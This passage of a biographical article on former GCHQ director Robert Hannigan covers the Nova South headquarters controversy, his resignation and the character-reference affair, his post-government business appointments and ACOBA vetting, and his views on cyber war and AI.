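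Two members of the ISC, Kevan Jones and Stewart Hosie, gave the decision some independent support in 2020. They said the committee had complained for years about overlapping cyber security teams and that the NCSC appeared to have solved the problem, while condemning the way GCHQ had chosen the NCSC's headquarters.

### The Nova South headquarters

The ISC asked for the business case in autumn 2016, while Hannigan was still director, and found that the chosen building's running costs were more than double those of the second choice. Its report, *GCHQ accommodation procurement: a case study*, came out in November 2020.

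Early in 2016, property consultants had drawn up a shortlist of sites for the NCSC's headquarters for GCHQ. An office in Canary Wharf, east London, which the government already leased, came first. Nova South, a new development in Victoria, near Westminster, tied for second place with a building in Shoreditch, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *GCHQ emphasised image over cost in search for NCSC headquarters, report finds*. Canary Wharf would have cost £3.1 million a year to run and Nova South £6.4 million, against a budget of £3.5 million.

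GCHQ preferred Nova South. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021) describes how GCHQ changed nine of the ten scores in that building's favour at the next stage, contrary to its own criteria. GCHQ then compared Nova South only with Canary Wharf, which the committee called a "no-hoper" because GCHQ had already made clear it would not go there. GCHQ later dropped cost from its key criteria.

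Sir Mark Lyall Grant, the National Security Adviser, was accountable for the spending as principal accounting officer. He advised Osborne to reject Nova South because it was poor value, would not be ready in time and would put other national security work at risk. Osborne chose it anyway in May 2016. He was right about the location if the centre's main job was to handle emergencies alongside ministers, but GCHQ had never formally required a site near Westminster. Nova South also missed the October 2016 deadline that had ruled out other buildings. The Queen opened it on 14 February 2017.

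Hencke (2020) used the committee's figures in *Britain’s Cyber Security Operations Undermined by Swanky Spies* to put the extra cost over the 15-year lease at about £50 million. GCHQ covered the annual shortfall from its main budget and, according to the committee, therefore could not pay for some repairs, security upgrades and data back-up work.

It is unclear how far Hannigan was personally responsible. None of the committee's 25 conclusions names him or mentions the director. In them, the committee criticises "GCHQ" and "GCHQ's management", and cites a GCHQ letter of 11 May 2016 as proof that GCHQ did not regard Canary Wharf as a realistic option. GCHQ told the committee that "we decided collectively as a leadership team" to accept the trade-off in spending. Hannigan led that team and so shares responsibility for the choice, but nothing published shows that he ordered the changes to the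 scores. His RUSI paper says only that GCHQ received permission to use the building "despite some opposition", and does not mention the cost.

GCHQ also told the committee that Nova South was Osborne's "pet project". According to the BBC's *GCHQ put 'image before cost' with new building*, documents from the time persuaded the committee that GCHQ's own preferences had mattered just as much.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, accepted that there were lessons to learn but defended the choice of Nova South. Johnson (2020) argued in *GCHQ Accommodation Procurement* that the building had let the NCSC start quickly, when Britain urgently needed to respond to attacks such as WannaCry, which disrupted computers around the world. WannaCry struck in May 2017, so it is a weak argument for a deadline seven months earlier, especially one that the building missed.

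The UK Government replied more fully in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2021). Ministers accepted that GCHQ should have weighted its criteria better, and reported that it had since set up a group to oversee its purchasing. They denied that the extra rent had affected operations and disputed that Osborne had overruled Lyall Grant, who approved the business case once GCHQ had answered his concerns. The records may not be good enough to settle whether Osborne overruled him. Hencke reported that the minutes of a meeting where the two men are thought to have argued had disappeared, and the government conceded that such decisions needed a clearer audit trail.

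### Openness and reorganisation

Hannigan also has a reputation for making GCHQ more open, and much of the evidence is public. The NCSC brought in staff from private companies to work beside its officials, published its technical reasoning and invited outside experts to challenge it. Levy's assessment of Active Cyber Defence gave detailed results after a year, which was unusual for a government cyber security programme. The centre also ran a national competition for schoolgirls, and about 8,000 took part in the first one. But most of the experts who wrote for the NCSC's website did so anonymously, and several hundred of its staff remained in GCHQ's secure buildings.

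Accounts of his directorship also credit him with reorganising the rest of GCHQ, but very little about this is public beyond the transfer of CESG and other teams to the NCSC. Very little is public either about the National Offensive Cyber Programme, Britain's effort to develop the means to attack an adversary's computer systems. GCHQ ran it jointly with the Ministry of Defence. Hannigan's biography says that he directed it "with military colleagues" but does not describe what the programme did.

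## Resignation, BlueVoyant and Wadham College, since 2017

Hannigan announced on 23 January 2017 that he would leave GCHQ, a little over two years after taking charge. In a letter to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, he gave personal reasons, writing that his government jobs had "all demanded a great deal of my ever patient and understanding family". He also thought a new director should be well established before GCHQ's centenary in 2019, and he offered to stay until the government found a successor. Civil Service World reported his claim to have begun the agency's greatest internal change for thirty years. Johnson and Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary, publicly praised his work and did not suggest any other reason for his departure.

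Donald Trump had become US president three days earlier. The Guardian reported speculation that Hannigan's sudden departure was related to British concerns about sharing intelligence with the new administration. No evidence for this has emerged since.

Sources differ on when in April 2017 Hannigan left. The government's press release *Foreign Secretary appoints new GCHQ Director* named Jeremy Fleming, the deputy director general of MI5, as his successor and said Fleming would start "around Easter", which fell on 16 April. *Business Appointment Application* (2017), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted the jobs of former officials, gives Hannigan's last day in the civil service as 30 April. He probably handed over to Fleming in mid-April and remained a civil servant until the end of the month.

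### The character reference

On 24 February 2019 The Mail on Sunday alleged that Hannigan had resigned after the National Crime Agency discovered that he had helped a family friend, a Catholic priest, avoid prison for possessing indecent images of children. Hannigan had given the priest a character reference in 2013, while working at the Foreign Office, and the priest later reoffended.

In a statement quoted by the Guernsey Press article *Former spy chiefs should not become media ‘talking heads’*, Hannigan responded that the priest's later crimes had appalled his family and "have shown that our judgment was completely wrong". He said government lawyers had verified that the correct steps were taken once he became director of GCHQ. He called it "a personal family matter" and declined to say more.

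The Intelligence and Security Committee confirmed part of the story in its annual report of December 2021. The National Security Adviser had told it that Hannigan gave the reference in a personal capacity but included his Foreign Office title, which a reader could have taken as a sign of official standing. The committee published nothing about whether the reference affected the sentence, so the claim that Hannigan helped the priest to avoid prison remains the newspaper's allegation. The committee also did not state outright that the reference caused the resignation, although its complaint about the official explanation makes little sense otherwise.

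That complaint was mainly about the government. In 2017 the committee had asked the Foreign Office whether there was anything it should know about the resignation. The Foreign Office assured it there was nothing to add to the "family reasons" given in public. After the newspaper's report, the committee asked the National Security Adviser why it had been misled, and at first got a short reply that did not answer the question.

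Further inquiries showed that investigators were still gathering evidence for a new case against the priest when Hannigan resigned. A few people in GCHQ, the Cabinet Office, the Government Legal Department and the National Crime Agency knew of the connection. The adviser said it "would not have been appropriate" to tell anyone else, including the committee, during the investigation.

This is a reason to withhold details, but a weaker reason to assure the committee that there was nothing more to tell. Its members regularly handle highly classified material and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. "Family reasons" may have been literally true, since the priest was a family friend, but it left out what an oversight body would most want to know. The committee acknowledged the criminal investigation but still insisted that the government tell it everything when the head of an intelligence agency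 leaves unexpectedly.

The committee had also asked what part GCHQ and Hannigan had each played in the investigation of the priest. It published no answer to either question and did not accuse Hannigan of interfering. It never held a formal inquiry, although The Mail on Sunday reported in March 2019 that one was under way.

In the government's statement on the day the report came out, ministers welcomed the committee's oversight in general terms and did not mention Hannigan. The statement is available on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

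### The Channel 4 documentary

The committee also criticised Hannigan's conduct after he left. By the summer of 2017 he was a regular commentator on security, giving interviews about encryption and Russian cyber attacks. His website's *Roles & Board Memberships* page lists him as a keynote speaker with a commercial agency.

In May 2019 Hannigan appeared in *The Hunt for Jihadi John*, a Channel 4 documentary about Mohammed Emwazi, a British member of Islamic State who had appeared in videos of hostages being killed. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, Hannigan gave operational details of how the intelligence agencies had identified Emwazi. The committee wrote to the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Mark Sedwill, to ask whether Hannigan had sought clearance and what the government would do about "an apparent breach of the Official Secrets Act", the law that restricts what serving and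 former intelligence staff may disclose.

Sedwill replied that the government had not endorsed the appearance. Fleming had written to Hannigan reminding him of his duty to protect information and to seek approval before discussing such matters in the media. The National Security Adviser later told the committee that the letter followed discussions in the Cabinet Office about possible unauthorised disclosures and the law that applied to them.

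The committee found it "very surprising" that a former agency head could disclose secrets on television without facing any substantive action. It thought this sent the wrong message to serving staff, who might be tempted to do the same or whose lives might depend on secrecy. But it called the disclosure an "apparent breach" and reported no prosecution or court finding. It did not identify the details it objected to, so outsiders cannot judge how damaging they were. Emwazi had died in 2015, which suggests that the concern was about the agencies' methods. The PA news agency contacted Hannigan for comment when the report came out, but the version of its story in the Guernsey Press includes no reply.

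The committee was also uneasy about former intelligence officials who build "lucrative" private careers on what they learned in office. It said people could apparently break the existing arrangements without penalty.

### How ACOBA vetted his new jobs

ACOBA advised the prime minister on the outside work that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on another former GCHQ official says the purpose of the rules was "to protect the integrity of the government". The rules addressed the risk that an employer might offer a job as a reward for a decision the official had made in government, or might gain an unfair advantage from the official's information and contacts. ACOBA asked the applicant's old department for its view before giving advice, and published its letter once the applicant had taken the job or it had been announced.

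In 2017 Hannigan applied to set up a consultancy that would advise on risk, mainly in cyber security. He proposed to start with three clients. Hiscox, an insurer, would pay him for "thought leadership" on cyber insurance, and BlueteamGlobal, a new American cyber security company, would pay him to head its European advisory board. He would also serve unpaid on the advisory board of Immersive Labs, a British start-up that tested and trained people in cyber skills.

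ACOBA saw little risk in the consultancy or in his work for Hiscox and Immersive Labs. Hannigan had had no official dealings with either company in his last two years in government, and GCHQ did not regulate cyber security. More than four months had passed since he left, and GCHQ argued that policy in this field dated quickly. Much of this reasoning relied on what Hannigan and GCHQ had told ACOBA. Its advice, which Theresa May accepted as prime minister, set four conditions:

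- he must not use or disclose privileged information from his government career;
- for two years, he must not lobby the UK government for his clients, or use his official contacts to influence policy or win them business;
- for two years, he must not advise anyone on a bid or contract directly related to GCHQ's work;
- for two years, he must ask ACOBA before accepting each new client.

The two-year limits expired at the end of April 2019.

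ACOBA treated the BlueteamGlobal job differently because the company had already announced Hannigan's appointment in its launch press release at the start of August. It registered its concern and refused to give retrospective advice, saying the public could have no confidence in a decision made after the announcement. It still expected him to observe the same conditions. It did not say whether he had known about the press release in advance. Hannigan went on to do the job without ACOBA's approval, and the only visible consequence was the published letter.

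ACOBA (2017) then approved Hannigan's paid work for the consultancy McKinsey, where he would advise private clients on organising their cyber security and help the firm expand its cyber security business. Hannigan said he might also work with foreign governments. McKinsey agreed to keep him out of its work for the British government. ACOBA's *Summary of business appointments applications* (2018) lists several smaller commissions, including one with Schillings International.

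Officials' applications now go to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. In *Commission with Carnall Farrar Ltd under her independent consultancy* (2026), for example, the Commission passes on advice that ACOBA had prepared in 2024 for another former official.

### BlueVoyant

BlueteamGlobal, later renamed BlueVoyant, was founded by Jim Rosenthal, a former chief operating officer of Morgan Stanley, and Tom Glocer, a former chief executive of Thomson Reuters. It launched with $125 million in funding, according to BlueVoyant's *BlueteamGlobal* (2017), and advertised its staff's experience in national security agencies. Hannigan was one of several recruits with this background. Fortune (2017) also named a former head of the US National Security Agency's Threat Operations Center and a former deputy commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli military cyber unit.

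The company watches clients' computer systems for signs of attack, supplies information about likely threats, and investigates breaches. It also monitors the security of clients' suppliers, because an attacker could reach a well-defended company through a weaker supplier. SecurityBrief US reported that in 2026 the company planned to replace periodic checks on suppliers with continuous automated monitoring.

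Hannigan took a larger role on 14 May 2018, when BlueVoyant (2018) named him Executive Chairman of BlueVoyant Europe and Global Head of Strategy. Rosenthal said the company would benefit from his experience "on an active, day-to-day basis". This time ACOBA did give advice. Its index of his cases, *Hannigan, Robert*, includes a letter it published that December about the European chairmanship.

His title has varied since then. Hannigan's website lists him as chairman of BlueVoyant International from 2017, although that year he chaired only the European advisory board. The same page calls him "Chairman of BlueVoyant", which is too broad. Glocer was the company's executive chairman in its early years, and BlueVoyant (2026) identified Rosenthal as chairman of the board when John Hernandez replaced him as chief executive in May 2026. RUSI describes Hannigan as BlueVoyant's "European Chairman"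 in a profile that mentions the reception of his 2024 book. He therefore most likely still chairs the company's business outside the United States in late 2026, though neither profile is dated.

Hannigan said in his ACOBA application in 2017 that BlueVoyant would not sell services to governments, and ACOBA had only his word for what the company intended. *James Rosenthal*, BlueVoyant's later profile of its co-founder, lists "government" among the company's customers. This does not show that he misled ACOBA or broke its conditions, since a new company can change its plans and the profile does not identify the government or state when the work began.

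In 2018, BlueVoyant also credited him with having "created" the first Cyber Security Strategy, and his website claims he drew it up. Both claims go further than what Hannigan wrote in his RUSI paper.

Outside BlueVoyant, he was a senior adviser to McKinsey from 2017 to 2021 and a special adviser to Hiscox from 2017 to 2020. In 2018 he became chair of the industry advisory board of LORCA, a government-backed programme to help cyber security companies grow.

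### Wadham and other academic posts

His first academic post after GCHQ was at RUSI, which announced him as an unpaid Senior Associate Fellow in January 2018. As director of GCHQ, he had automatically had a seat on the institute's advisory board. ACOBA saw nothing improper in the appointment and noted that other former intelligence chiefs had taken similar posts. At the same time, it approved his unpaid trusteeship of the Bletchley Park Trust, which runs a museum at the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

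RUSI has since made him a Distinguished Fellow. He is also a Senior Fellow of Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs and a Fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, according to Wadham College. He received the CMG, a British honour, in 2013 for services to national security, and the US Intelligence Distinguished Public Service Medal in 2017.

Wadham made him an honorary fellow in November 2015, while he was running GCHQ. He was named its next Warden in May 2021 and succeeded Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, that summer. The college therefore chose him after The Mail on Sunday had published its allegations, but before the Intelligence and Security Committee published its account of them.

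Hannigan discussed his return in *From Wadham to GCHQ and back*, a 2023 University of Oxford interview. He found Wadham "still very informal and welcoming" and praised its work to admit students from a wider range of backgrounds. He thought he had come to Oxford too young and would have got more out of it after a few years of work. He wondered whether he should have studied engineering or English literature instead of classics. He said GCHQ was similar to a college's senior common room in that both were full of "seriously academic people" doing research.

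The interview also confirms that Hannigan trained as a teacher, and adds that early in his career he taught English at a school in Feltham, on London's western edge. He then moved to Northern Ireland, where he stayed for ten years and where his children were born. If he left in 2007, he must have arrived about three years before he joined the Northern Ireland Office, which would explain the "nearly ten years" in Belfast mentioned on his website.

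### *Counter-Intelligence*

In 2024 Hannigan published *Counter-Intelligence: What the Secret World Can Teach Us About Problem-Solving and Creativity*, a book about Bletchley Park and GCHQ in which he argues that people outside intelligence can learn from how codebreakers and their successors approached difficult problems. He had drawn on the same history in his 2016 speech on encryption. That year, while still director, he had also written a foreword to *The GCHQ Puzzle Book*, which became a Christmas best-seller and raised money for mental health charities.

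The Economist chose *Counter-Intelligence* as one of its best books of the year. A reviewer in The Times Literary Supplement called it "the best recruitment manual for an intelligence agency I have ever read", praise that also suggests a flattering portrait of GCHQ. The RUSI Journal highly recommended it too, though Hannigan is a fellow at RUSI.

### Cyber war and artificial intelligence

In the 2023 interview with the University of Oxford, Hannigan said people often exaggerated the threat of cyber attacks by states. Many commentators had expected Russia to open its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with a devastating cyber attack. He said Russia had attacked Ukrainian systems heavily beforehand, but expected a quick victory and wanted to use the country's telecommunications afterwards. He added that cyber attacks could also spread and damage the attacker's own side. He concluded that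 they were most useful in the run-up to a war and would not replace conventional fighting.

He drew a more encouraging lesson from Ukraine in autumn 2025, when he spoke from a conference in Riyadh for The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief*. Ukraine had kept its systems running by moving data abroad and getting help from allied governments, technology companies and its own citizens. Shortly before, a cyber attack had hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and another on baggage-handling software had disrupted airports. Hannigan said that governments could advise and regulate but could not defend everybody, so companies had to protect themselves and prepare to recover quickly. They also had to worry about their suppliers, who might number tens of thousands.

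This gives companies more responsibility than his case for Active Cyber Defence did. The two positions are compatible if the government blocks common attacks and large companies deal with the rest. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since BlueVoyant sells the kind of supplier monitoring he recommended.

His remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) have been fairly general. In 2023 he told the University of Oxford that a "tsunami" of AI-generated material was coming and that people would increasingly be unable to tell what was false. He considered this loss of trust more urgent than "killer robots", and complained that politicians and regulators lacked the skills to understand the technology. In autumn 2025 he told The Cipher Brief that he worried most about how businesses and governments were adopting AI. They had spent 20 or 30 years building a digital economy on software whose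 designers had not made security a priority, and he feared they would repeat the mistake. He singled out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data an AI system learns from so that the system gives wrong or harmful results.
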